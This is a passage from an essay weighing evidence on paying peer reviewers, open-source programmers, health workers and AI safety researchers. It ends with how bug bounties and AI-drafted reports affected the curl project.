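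This modest gain was expensive, at roughly $1,650 for each additional report. The journal paid $51,500 for the 206 reports that came from 414 paid invitations. At the unpaid rate, those invitations would have produced about 175 reports, so most of the money went to people who would have done the review anyway. Cotton and colleagues' *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, puts the cost of paying every referee at nearly $150,000 a year.

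Payment made reviews eight days faster at the economics journal but only one day faster at the medical journal, probably because the conditions for payment differed. The economists had to meet a deadline, while the medical referees only had to submit a report. Of the medical referees who accepted a paid invitation, 94% submitted a report, compared with 88% of those who accepted an unpaid one. The medical referees were also fast even without payment, which left less room for improvement.

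Biology Open tied its payments to speed and quality. For a pilot in the second half of 2024, the journal signed up 80 reviewers in advance. Some received £220 per manuscript and had one working day to accept or decline it. Others received £600 a quarter and agreed to take up to three manuscripts in that time. All had four working days to report. The editor scored each report 0, 50 or 100, and a reviewer who scored 0 would get no money and no further invitations. Every report scored 100, according to *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors.

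*Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that two of the journal's ten academic editors used the scheme for all their manuscripts. Authors waited an average of 4.6 working days for a first decision on these 20 manuscripts, about a tenth of the usual time according to the journal's editorial *Biology Open 2024*.

In 2025 the journal extended the scheme to most direct submissions. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that reviewers under contract accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% for conventional requests, and that 98% of those who accepted sent a report, compared with 87%. The journal therefore got about 66 reports from every 100 invitations to contracted reviewers and 20 from every 100 conventional requests. The average wait was 5.5 working days with paid review and 37.7 with conventional review.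 Editors gave fewer low scores to the paid reports. They accepted 59% of the manuscripts that went through paid review and 61% of the others.

The £220 fee is unlikely to have done all this by itself, since Critical Care Medicine offered a similar sum and gained only a day. The Biology Open reviewers had agreed to work fast before any manuscript arrived, so academics who dislike deadlines presumably never signed up. The manuscripts also differed. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that conventional review still handled papers for which no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, as well as some that sister journals had rejected. Good reviewers may be harder to find for such papers at any price. The fee may have mattered mostly because it made a contract possible. An editor can hardly hold a volunteer to a four-day deadline, and has no fee to withhold if the volunteer's report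 is poor.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. Commenters on PREreview, a site where researchers review preprints, pointed out that the editors knew which reports the journal had paid for, and that a three-point scale is crude. They put the pilot's total cost at more than £2,000 a manuscript and expected it to fall to £500 to £1,000 if the scheme ran for longer. Gorelick, who edits the journal and co-wrote the pilot study, takes its steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% as a sign that rigour has not suffered. But reviewers could miss more errors without changing the number of papers that editors accept. None of the three journals ran a better test, which would be to give paid and unpaid reviewers the same manuscript with known errors and count how many each group found.

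It is also unclear whether payment would work as well if many journals adopted it. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a sceptical blog post, treats this as the key question. A referee with one paid request among ten may do that one first and delay the other nine. Chetty and colleagues found no such delay at other journals, but they studied a single journal that offered money for a limited time.

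*Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a four-year-old psychology journal that pays $100 a review and has more than 500 registered reviewers. Its founder, Jonas Kunst, argues that unpaid review produces late, thin reports and excludes researchers who can't afford to work for free. The journal has no unpaid group for comparison, but his point about who can afford to volunteer also applies to AI safety.

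### Paid review for alignment research

Alignment researchers have begun to pay reviewers too. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal first tried it for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for summarising the discussion. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to follow up after the conference. This fits what happened at the other journals, since the organisers paid for the report and set no terms for the follow-up. They note, however, that the conference deadline may also have made reviewers work faster.

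The organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 a review for the journal itself. One possible schedule starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, sent in a week early, would earn $600. The earlier trials support the bonus for speed. None of them tested a similar bonus for quality, which is likelier to cause disputes because an editor has to decide which reviews are excellent. The organisers list such disputes among the risks, along with favouritism and the appearance that researchers are pocketing philanthropic money. They say they will change or drop the payments if the effects are perverse.

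They also intend to let reviewers use AI freely, which makes a fast report weaker evidence that anyone read the paper closely. A speed bonus may then partly reward reviewers for having a model read the paper for them.

Some of the best-qualified reviewers, including most staff of Britain's AISI, can't take the money. The journal will let them name a charity to receive it instead, but its organisers expect this to be a much weaker incentive.

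### Paid programmers and volunteers

Companies have long paid some open-source programmers to work alongside volunteers, and for more than two decades researchers have asked both groups about their motives. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) pools 41 studies of open-source projects and related ones, including citizen science and crowdsourcing contests. Its main analysis covers 29 separate groups and 9,632 people.

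People who earn money from the work, or care about earning it, enjoy it slightly more than others do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money drove out enjoyment. Across 11 groups, the average correlation between enjoyment and monetary reward is 0.21, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.34. Results for individual groups run from −0.21, among people solving research problems for prizes, to 0.47, in an experiment with a wiki.

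At least seven of those 11 groups answered questions about how much money they expected or wanted. Only the study of developers at Apache, a large open-source organisation, clearly recorded whether people received any money, and it found a correlation of 0.04. The overall figure therefore shows mainly that people can enjoy the work and also want money for it, which is a weaker finding than showing that a salary doesn't reduce their enjoyment.

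Effort correlated more strongly with actual pay (0.34) than with a desire for pay (0.17). The first figure comes from only four groups and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap, so the true difference could be small. Money and effort were also much more strongly correlated in open source (0.32) than in contests and the other settings (0.05). Payment in open source usually means a job, whereas most people who enter a contest win nothing.

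One comparison did suggest that money crowds out enjoyment as a motive, but Omidmand and Nosratabadi rightly declare the test invalid. The correlation between enjoyment and effort was 0.10 where contributors could earn money and 0.51 where they couldn't. But only four groups worked without rewards. Three of them come from a single article on citizen science, and the fourth had the highest correlations in the collection.

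The conclusion that money does not crowd out enjoyment then depends on the correlation of 0.21 and one indirect check. In that check, the link between payment and effort varied less from study to study than the link between enjoyment and effort, though it should have varied more if people took payment as control in some places and as thanks in others.

The pooled studies also suggest that people's stated plans may not match what they do. Enjoyment, altruism and a sense of belonging together had a correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with the work they did. For money, reputation and career, the figures were 0.32 and 0.28. The contrast depends partly on one extreme value from a dissertation. Still, a safety researcher who sincerely says in a survey that she would carry on unpaid may not find the time to do so.

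Omidmand and Nosratabadi offer two explanations for their results. One is that an employer who pays a volunteer to work on a project she loves sets aside hours for it, so she no longer has to fit it around her job. The other is that companies hire volunteers who already enjoy the work, so paid programmers would enjoy it more than average even if being paid didn't affect their enjoyment.

Hiring of this kind can hide a loss of enthusiasm. Suppose a hundred volunteers rate their enjoyment of the work from 0 to 10. A company hires 20 who answer 9, and the other 80 average 5. A year later, the paid programmers' ratings have dropped to 7 and the volunteers' haven't changed. A researcher who surveys everyone then will find that the paid programmers enjoy the work more, by 7 to 5, even though each of them has lost two points since the company started paying. Most of the pooled studies surveyed people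 only once, so they can't rule this out.

*Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers* (Roberts, Hann and Slaughter, 2006), a study of Apache developers, has the same weakness. It combined a survey of 288 developers with records of their contributions. Developers who were paid and those who cared about status contributed more than average, while enjoyment made no significant difference to how much people contributed. Paid developers were less likely to be working on the software because they needed it themselves. They reported no less enjoyment than unpaid ones, but the result could be the same if employers had hired people who enjoyed the work more and pay had then slightly reduced their enjoyment.

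### The same programmers before and after sponsorship

In May 2019 GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, began letting people donate money to individual programmers. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that sponsored programmers were more active than those who had looked for sponsors without success. The donations may have encouraged them to do more, or donors may just prefer programmers who are already busy.

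Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* by using monthly records of about 100,000 GitHub users. Programmers had to opt in before anyone could sponsor them, so the researchers could separate the effect of hoping for money from the effect of receiving it. The hope alone led users who opted in to increase their new projects, their reports of bugs and other issues, and their changes to code by more than 50% compared with users who didn't.

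After receiving their first donation, sponsored programmers started fewer new projects and did less community work than others who had opted in to sponsorship, and the decline in new projects lasted. They changed code as often as before. The amount of money they received made no difference. GitHub at first matched donations up to $5,000 during a programmer's first year, so some programmers' sponsorship income roughly halved when the matching stopped. This drop had no detectable effect on their work either.

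Conti and colleagues interpret the decline as crowding out. Under Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model, a donation may lead a programmer to suspect that others find the task hard or dull. That seems a strange inference for someone who has done the task for years, and there are simpler explanations. The researchers compare the initial burst of work to that of an assistant professor before tenure, and programmers who worked unusually hard to attract sponsors may return to their normal pace once they have some. Many programmers also promise their sponsors something in return, such as priority help with bugs or an hour's consulting. If donations come because of one popular project, its owner has a good reason to maintain it instead of starting another. These explanations don't require programmers to enjoy the work less, and the activity records can't measure enjoyment.

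*Open-Source Software Creators*, a summary for general readers from NBER, the American economics research organisation that circulated the study, presents money as a possible disincentive for these programmers. But the study estimates that the programme increased the number of new projects overall, because the burst outweighed the decline.

### From fees and donations to a salary

The finding that applies best to AI safety is that pay gives people time. A student who spends eight hours a week on alignment research around another job could work 40 hours with a fellowship. She would produce more in total even if her hourly output fell by three-quarters, a far larger drop than any of the experiments on motivation suggest. But raising the pay of someone who already works full-time on safety adds no hours, so the evidence that paid programmers do more than volunteers doesn't support it. A funder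 who wants to justify higher salaries has to argue that they attract or keep better people.

Employers can also use pay to set terms, as Biology Open did, and people seem to respond to whatever the terms cover. Referees met deadlines when the money depended on them, and sponsored programmers kept writing code but cut back on new projects and community work. In AI safety, the equivalent of those neglected tasks would be exploring an unfashionable question, answering a newcomer's emails and checking someone else's result. A salaried researcher may neglect these even if they still interest her, because nobody asks about them at her annual review. Her manager, unlike a crowd of anonymous donors, can add them to her job description.

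Researchers with small, unrestricted grants are more like the sponsored programmers. They choose their own projects and may have worked hard to get a funder's attention. Sponsorship is a less reliable income than most grants, though. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), an early study of the scheme, found that 76% of sponsors had sponsored someone only once. A programmer who expects the donations to stop has less reason to start a year-long project.

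The reassuring results on quality apply least to AI safety work. Editors can decide within days whether a report helped them, and they found paid reports about as helpful as unpaid ones. But a new method for detecting deception in AI models might convince a funder even if it doesn't work. Cerasoli and colleagues found that interest predicts the quality of work better than incentives do, and a gradual loss of care wouldn't show up in a count of code changes or a three-point score.

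Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend following the same contributors before and after pay begins. An AI safety fellowship could do this cheaply by asking all applicants how interesting they find the work before announcing decisions, then asking them again a year later, including those the fellowship narrowly turned down.

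## Whether higher pay changes who does the work

The case for higher salaries in AI safety depends on whom they attract and keep. One long-standing argument is that they attract the wrong people, because those who care about a cause will accept a modest salary, and those who hold out for a large one presumably care less. By this reasoning, an employer who offers low pay will deter the less committed applicants.

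Femida Handy and Eliakim Katz argued in 1998 that charities need managers they can trust, because donors can't easily check how their money is used. Paying less than companies do helps charities find such managers by putting off people who would want the job mainly for the income. In 2005 Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak analysed organisations with a mission, such as schools. In their model, workers who share the mission need smaller bonuses to work hard, so organisations benefit from hiring people who share their aims.

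Pay can lower the average motivation of the people who take part without weakening anyone's motives. In the earlier example, a hundred people value a task at anything from 0 to 100, and each takes part only if that value plus any payment exceeds 60. The 40 who take part unpaid value the task at 80 on average. With a payment of 40, everyone who values the task above 20 takes part. That makes 80 people, and the average falls to 60, though the first 40 still take part and value the task as much as before. An employer with room for everyone has gained 40 workers. An employer with only 40 places who can't tell the applicants apart will give about half of them to newcomers, who value the task at only 40 on average.

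The usual reply is that low pay also keeps out able people with other offers, and people with debts or families. A second hundred people in the example might value the task exactly as the first hundred do but face a cost of 120, because they would give up a better job or struggle to support their children. None of them would take part unpaid, although 40 of them care as much as the first group's volunteers. With a payment of 40, 20 of them would join. These 20 value the task at 90 on average, more than the original volunteers, because only the keenest would accept the remaining cost of 80. Low pay therefore selects for both commitment and the ability to afford the job, and an employer who looks only at who turned up can't separate the two.

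People also accept lower pay for reasons that have little to do with a cause. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that biologists received as they finished their postdoctoral training. Employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer less money. The pattern appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person, since the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way. An alignment researcher who takes a pay cut to join a nonprofit may likewise be accepting less money for the freedom to publish and choose her own problems. That suggests she is interested in research, but it doesn't show that she would drop a favourite problem for a more important one.

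### Three recruitment experiments

In the summer of 2011, Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 people to identify missing public services in some of the country's poorest municipalities and help get them provided. The programme advertised the job in 106 places and set the salary at random, offering 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41 (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service.

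The higher salary attracted stronger applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job than applicants at the low-salary sites, who had averaged 3,480, and they solved half a problem more on a 12-item reasoning test. They also scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about public service motivation, though this result was borderline. But they were only about as likely to report having volunteered in the past year, and ten percentage points less likely to report having done charity work.

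Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that higher pay attracted less motivated people. The questionnaire supports this better than the charity work does, but applicants for a government job have an obvious reason to sound public-spirited. The researchers asked everyone to sign an honour code and took contact details for previous employers, and argue that any misreporting was probably small and unrelated to the salary on offer. They measured only who applied and who accepted, so the experiment can't show whether the better-paid recruits did the job better.

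Higher pay helped to fill posts. Of the people selected for an offer at the lower salary, 43% took the job. The higher salary raised that by 15 percentage points, mostly because recruiters could still reach more of the candidates three or four weeks after the exam. Among the candidates they reached, pay mattered most for jobs far from home. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, about 80% accepted at the higher salary and 25% at the lower.

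In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, higher pay can attract people who care more. A person gets w + π from the job, where w is the salary and π is how much she values public service, and she applies if this is at least v, what she could expect elsewhere. If π and v are unrelated, a higher salary brings in people with less π, as in the example of the hundred. But suppose the qualities that make people public-spirited also make them valuable to other employers, so that v = 2π, with π spread evenly from 0 to 100. Then people apply only if their π is no higher than the salary. At a salary of 50, the applicants' average π is 25. Raising the salary to 60 adds people with a π between 50 and 60, who are more public-spirited than anyone who applied before, and the average rises to 30.

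Erika Deserranno found the opposite in Uganda, where the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women to visit households, give basic health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. The women would earn no salary but would sell soap, salt and other goods at a small profit. Existing workers' earnings varied enormously, so BRAC could advertise very different amounts without changing the actual terms. *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015) gives a full account of the experiment, which she later published as *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019).

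J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes recruitment in 315 communities. Women saw a leaflet that gave either the highest (about $59), the average (about $9) or the lowest (about $2) monthly earnings of existing workers. There were about three applicants for each vacancy when the leaflet gave the highest figure, and about two when it gave the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while those who had never volunteered in health were three times as likely.

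BRAC then appointed one woman per village, 301 in all. Deserranno gave them a chance to donate privately to a health charity, and those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest. About a third of the highest-figure group quit within two years, compared with about a fifth of the lowest-figure group. The more generous women, and those who had volunteered before, tended to stay longer and do more of the work.

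Some of those who quit may have been disappointed rather than uncommitted, because the leaflet had led them to expect far more than most of them would earn. When Deserranno accounted for how prosocial the women were, the gap in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Her measures don't explain the other 60%, and disappointment is an obvious possible cause. An employer that actually paid the higher amount might keep more of the people it attracted.

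The third experiment tested the appeal of a career rather than a salary. In 2010 Zambia's government created a new civil service post for health workers in remote communities, work that charities had mostly given to volunteers. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned the 48 participating districts to one of two recruitment posters. One invited people to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. The other asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay, which started at $290 a month for the new post and $530 for a nurse.

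The career poster attracted applicants with better school results, and 25% of them hoped to reach a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19% of applicants who saw the community poster. The career-poster applicants scored slightly lower on a measure of prosocial motivation, though a gap that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Part of the measure was whether people expected to stay in their community, so an ambitious applicant who cared a great deal about her patients could still score lower.

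Ashraf and colleagues then made sure everyone they hired faced the same incentives. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities. To check that this had worked, the researchers asked recruits to divide 50 beans among cards showing possible benefits of the job. Before the training, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others. Afterwards the two groups answered similarly, so any difference in how they worked should reflect who they were rather than what they had been promised.

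Recruits from the career districts visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter. The researchers drew on phone records, clinic records and their own household survey, so recruits could hardly have produced the whole result just by looking busy. The feared rush into higher posts didn't happen. By 2019, only five of the original 307 workers had applied to train for one.

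### Why the results differ

The Ugandan women knew less about the job than the applicants in Mexico. Neither BRAC nor the job had existed in their villages, so most of what they knew came from the leaflet. In a separate experiment with about 6,800 women, Deserranno asked some of them about the job. Among those shown the lowest earnings figure, 40% thought people would do it mainly to make money. The share was seven percentage points higher among those shown the highest figure, who also expected to spend more of their time selling. Volunteers who didn't apply may have cared just as much about health but concluded that this was a sales job.

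In Mexico, the higher salary was a third more than the lower one, while in Uganda the highest advertised figure was 28 times the lowest. A public post is still recognisable as a public post when it pays another 1,250 pesos a month, and a job at a well-known AI safety group would presumably stay just as recognisable if the group raised its salaries by a third. A new, unknown organisation has more reason to worry about what a very high salary suggests to applicants.

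How employers choose among the applicants matters at least as much. Zambia's selection panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and strongly favoured those with the best school results. Being among the top three in skills raised a candidate's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with three to seven points for being among the most prosocial. Favouring skill did not lead to less prosocial recruits, because the most skilled applicants were about as prosocial in the career districts as in the others. Only the weaker applicants were less prosocial there, and the panels rejected most of them.

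To see why, suppose the second hundred people in the earlier example have a cost of 120 because they are abler and have better offers. With a payment of 40, the pool contains 80 people from the first group, who value the task at 60 on average, and 20 from the second, who value it at 90 on average. Hiring at random from this pool gives an average of 66, while hiring the 20 ablest gives an average of 90. Ashraf and colleagues' model uses the same reasoning, that someone who could earn much more elsewhere must have a strong reason for applying. Their estimates for applicants of different ranks are imprecise, but the recruits' later performance supports the idea.

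BRAC had much less room to choose. A typical village had only two or three applicants, so if a committed woman didn't apply, BRAC had no one to take her place. Deserranno also found little difference in education or income between women recruited with different leaflets, perhaps because few people in the villages had much better alternatives. Advertising the high figure therefore attracted less motivated recruits without attracting more able ones. Mexico's programme rejected people who scored below seven on the reasoning test and then made offers at random within broad groups, which is useful for research but an unusual way to hire.

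A laboratory experiment suggests that employers will, by default, put ability first. In *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, Leal (2025) had 20 people at a Canadian university take an addition test, decide how many of ten tokens to share with a stranger, and then do two simple jobs. Another 96 people, acting as managers, saw each worker's two scores and put a price on that worker, knowing that in one of the jobs a worker could earn more by shirking, at the manager's expense.

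Even for that job, managers valued one more correct answer about three times as highly as one more token shared. Managers from science and engineering valued it more than eight times as highly. The most generous third of managers gave generosity 76% more weight than the rest did. Sharing tokens is a rough stand-in for wanting to prevent harm from AI, and 20 workers is a small pool. But most technical safety teams consist of scientists and engineers, so they may tend to hire the most impressive coder and assume that person wants to prevent harm. Managers who care strongly about safety themselves may correct for this, at least while they do the hiring.

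All three field experiments took place where good jobs were scarce. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job, and in the Zambian communities just over half of those eligible were out of work or working unpaid. Higher pay there may draw in capable people who had few other options. People with the skills for AI safety usually have several options, so low pay probably hurts the employer more and a small increase is less likely to change anything.

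### What AI companies and nonprofits offer

Fore (2026) reports in an August Fortune article, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. These engineers also receive shares. The company had more than 2,500 employees and was aiming for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. These salaries don't show what Anthropic pays its safety researchers, but many of the people a safety team wants could work as either engineers or safety researchers.

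Governments tend to have fixed pay scales, which make it hard to pay one kind of specialist more. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and helped start many AI safety groups, have suggested that nonprofits pay up to 80% of what companies pay. For an engineer in Anthropic's salary range, that would be $256,000 to $324,000, more than many charities would consider. One version of the proposal lowers the percentage as salaries rise, to 60% for someone who could earn $200,000. At 60%, the same engineer would get $192,000 to $243,000.

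She would also give up the shares, which could be worth more than the salary if the company does well. So even a nonprofit that matched Anthropic's base pay would be asking for a large financial sacrifice. Coefficient Giving's advice to budget for higher pay narrows the gap, but the remaining difference still screens out people who are unwilling to accept less money.

Low nonprofit pay sorts safety researchers partly by what they think of the AI companies, not just by whether they care more about safety or money, because the companies have safety teams too. A committed researcher can join one and earn as much as her colleagues in product development. If she turns that down for a nonprofit at half the pay, she may be more committed, or she may distrust the company, want to publish freely or prefer a smaller team. Low pay may therefore leave nonprofits with few people who understand the companies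 from the inside.

### The dispute over nonprofit salaries

Effective altruists have argued about this for years. The case for moderate salaries is based on the discretion people have in a small organisation. A researcher who chooses her own questions may drift towards the most stimulating ones if she cares a little less about the outcome. An operations manager helps to choose the next employee and tends to pick someone similar. No single appointment does much harm, but after several rounds of hiring, people with other priorities could be in the majority. Interviewers can't reliably detect small differences in altruism, but a lower salary deters some of the less altruistic applicants.

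High pay may even put off the people these organisations most want. Someone who wants to make as much difference as possible will ask who would get the job if she didn't. If the salary is high, she may assume that another good candidate will take it, so she may go where she seems harder to replace.

A more pointed version of this concern applies to people who decide the direction of alignment research. Nobody has a dependable test of whether a line of research will make a more capable AI system safe. A researcher who wants to solve the problem will keep asking whether her work helps, but one who is there for money or status only needs to convince funders and colleagues, so she has more reason to do work that looks important. She can write good proposals and publish regularly without making anyone safer. Higher pay brings in such people without changing what they want, and it makes them harder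 to spot because nobody sees whether they would have taken the job for less.

The proponent of this view objects to giving influence over research to people who won't work for less than $250,000, but would happily pay a researcher in the San Francisco area $100,000 or $125,000, and wouldn't mind if someone willing to work for that amount received $250,000. On this view, curiosity is an acceptable motive as well as altruism, because a curious researcher also wants to know whether her idea works. The argument is weaker for engineers, who mostly carry out other people's plans.

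The figures are out of date. A senior engineer who leaves Anthropic for a $250,000 salary gives up at least $70,000 a year in base pay, as well as her shares, so her insistence on $250,000 hardly shows that she is motivated by money. Any fixed threshold becomes stricter each time the companies raise their salaries.

Supporters of higher salaries argue that willingness to accept low pay is a poor test of whether someone suits AI safety work. Many people in the wider charity world would accept $60,000 without sharing an AI safety group's priorities or having much patience for evidence against their own views. Some people with excellent judgement and a deep concern about AI would refuse it. An employer who wants careful, open-minded researchers would do better to test for those qualities directly, for instance by asking candidates to criticise a research plan they like.

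Low pay is also hardest on experienced people. A graduate without children may barely notice the gap between a nonprofit salary and what she could otherwise earn, but a 45-year-old may have a mortgage and be giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2018 surveys, leaders of effective altruist organisations said they were short of experienced managers and specialists, while young applicants with excellent degrees were struggling to find any job in the movement. Salaries were surely only part of the reason, but cutting them would make that imbalance worse.

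Overpaying people who are committed to AI safety may waste little money, because they can give the extra away. High salaries also attract people who might otherwise work on making AI systems more capable. Some have argued that a nonprofit should pay these people $250,000 just to stop them doing that work. This helps only if AI companies struggle to replace them, and companies offering salaries like Anthropic's can probably replace them quickly.

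Many people hold some of both views. One commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggested that obstacles to joining might usefully filter for people who "really are committed". The commenter acknowledged that family commitments could stop someone however much they cared, but still thought such filters were underrated.

The three experiments don't settle the dispute, but they weaken the broadest claim for low pay. In Zambia, offering advancement led to better results because the selection panels could choose well among the people who responded. The panels had exam results to go by, and Ashraf and colleagues could weigh children to see whether the work had helped. An AI safety group hiring a programmer can similarly set a coding test and see whether the code runs. A group hiring someone to set its research agenda has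 much weaker evidence, both when it hires and for years afterwards. If moderate pay is justified anywhere, it is for those few posts.

The Ugandan evidence gives a little support to the worry that well-paid people favour work that looks important. The women recruited with the lowest pay figure were more likely to visit households with pregnant women or young children, which take more time to find and serve. But the Zambian recruits who came for a career produced gains they could not have faked. Neither side has tested whether well-paid safety researchers favour work that looks important.

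### Asking candidates about money

An employer that doesn't want to lower pay can instead ask applicants what they care about. According to Fore, who cites the news site Axios, Anthropic's interviewers have been asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless as a result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the company's mission.

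A low salary is a convincing test of motivation because accepting it means giving up money, whereas anyone can say the right thing in an interview. Someone who mainly wants the shares can reply that she would be sad but proud, and the interviewer can't check. Fore also reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews. Now that the question is public, any competent coach will have a good answer ready. The strongest argument for moderate salaries is that willingness to take less money becomes more valuable as separate evidence as people learn what safety organisations like to hear.

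One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had told an interviewer they "would not be happy" and would rather combine good ethics with a lasting business. It would be a pity if an AI safety company rejected people for such answers. Almost anyone would be unhappy to lose several million dollars, and a person can be unhappy about a decision and still support it. If interviewers mark down honest replies, the company will hire fewer candid people and more people who give polished answers.

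The question can still be useful in smaller ways. It probably identifies people who have never thought about a conflict between safety and profit, and a good interviewer can learn a lot by asking what evidence would justify such a decision. Like the community poster in Zambia, it also tells applicants something about the job, so those who would hate to work for a company that might abandon its products can withdraw. But applicants hear the question only after they have seen the salary and applied, and few will withdraw at that point over an event they think unlikely.

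The company could make the test more costly for candidates by letting them trade some of their shares for guaranteed cash worth somewhat less. Those who accept would have less to lose if the company stops for safety reasons. But their choice would still be hard to interpret, since a cautious person with no interest in safety might also take the cash, especially after a fall in AI share prices. Candidates also can't know how they will feel in five years, when they may be relying on the shares to pay for a house.

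### What career records can and can't show

Training programmes and fellowships for AI safety often report how many of their former participants now work in the field. These figures are useful to donors but are weak evidence about the effect of pay. A fellowship might find that 80 of its 100 alumni have safety jobs three years later. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway, because they were keen enough to apply and good enough to be chosen. If 70 of 100 narrowly rejected applicants also have safety jobs, the fellowship accounts for about ten of the 80 careers. Even for those ten, the training or the contacts might have mattered more than the stipend.

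Surveys of people now working on safety also miss everyone who never applied because the salary was too low, and everyone who left for better pay. If most respondents say money matters little to them, that may be because people who cared more about it have gone elsewhere. The rise in headcount from 400 to 1,100 in three years doesn't show the effect of pay either, because interest in AI grew enormously over the same period and would have drawn people in at almost any salary.

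An employer could learn more by recording what each person who turned down an offer was earning, what they chose instead and how highly the hiring panel had rated them. If the strongest candidates keep choosing companies that do no safety work, the case for raising salaries is strong. If they mostly join other safety teams, the field has lost little, and raising offers would partly mean bidding against those teams for the same people.

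A fellowship could also copy the Mexican experiment at little expense. It could advertise the same programme at different universities, randomly assigning each university an advertised stipend of, say, $5,000 or $8,000 a month, and pay everyone it accepts the higher amount. This would show whom the extra money attracts without disappointing anyone. Two years later, assessors who don't know which advertisement each fellow saw could judge the fellows' research. The campaigns would have to differ only in the advertised stipend, and a single year's intake might be too small to show anything but a large effect.

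## What a reward for each flaw found does to the reports

A software project that offers a bounty usually can't choose who sends reports, whereas an employer that offers a high salary can turn down most applicants. The project's maintainers have to check a report to learn whether it is any good. The effect of the bounty therefore depends on how long a report takes to write and to check.

### The hunter's choice

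Suppose a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for bounties, notices something odd in a program and wonders whether to report it. She puts the chance that the maintainers will pay her at p, and the reward is R. Writing the report costs her c, mostly in time. If she cares only about money, she submits it when

pR > c.

With a 5% chance of a $2,500 reward, the report is worth $125 to her on average. If it would take four hours to write and she values her time at $40 an hour, c is $160 and she doesn't bother. If an AI system drafts the report and she spends only five minutes on it, c falls to about $3. The report is then well worth sending, and so is any other report with a better than one-in-800 chance of payment.

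Checking a report takes as long as before. Daniel Stenberg, founder and leader of the open-source project curl, explains in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes for as long as three hours. If three people spend an hour each and 5% of reports are real, the team spends 60 hours for every real flaw. If only one in 800 is real, it spends 2,400 hours. The sponsor pays $2,500 per real flaw in both cases, so the extra hours don't show up in the bounty budget.

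Cutting the reward from $2,500 to $500 would barely reduce the number of weak reports. A hunter whose reports cost $3 each to produce would still send any with a better than one-in-170 chance of being paid. But a skilled hunter who expects to spend 40 hours, worth $1,600, for an 80% chance of payment would stop looking, because her expected reward would drop from $2,000 to $400.

A deposit would work better. If each report required $50, returned only when the flaw was real, a $3 report would be worth sending only if the chance of a real flaw was at least about one in 50, instead of one in 800. The skilled hunter would expect to lose only $10 of the deposit. Stenberg thought such a fee would probably slow the bad reports, but he considered it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and he had no system for collecting it. HackerOne, the company whose website handled curl's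 reports, lowers a hunter's reputation score after a bad report. This works a little like a deposit, but people with no reputation to lose can open a new account.

The p in the formula is the hunter's own estimate, which can be far too high. Stenberg suspects that many people who send worthless reports believe they are helping, because a chatbot has convinced them that the flaw is real. Hunters may also value the credit for a discovery or the thought of protecting users. Someone who values those at $100 when the flaw is real would never spend $160 of her time on an unpaid report, but she would spend $3 of it if she thought the flaw had more than a 3% chance of being real. Making reports quicker to write can therefore increase their number even where nobody offers money.

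### The years when curl paid

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The project began its bounty in April 2019. A fund called the Internet Bug Bounty later took over the payments, which were roughly $500 for a flaw of low severity, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

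Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* counts 477 reports in the bounty's first five and a half years. The maintainers confirmed 73 of them (15%) as real vulnerabilities. Another 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described nothing wrong. Twenty-seven people shared $84,260 in rewards. Five of them earned 69% of the money, and one of those five, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the 69 rewarded flaws. The bounty had in effect hired a few experts whom curl could hardly have identified in advance, and Stenberg considered it a clear success.

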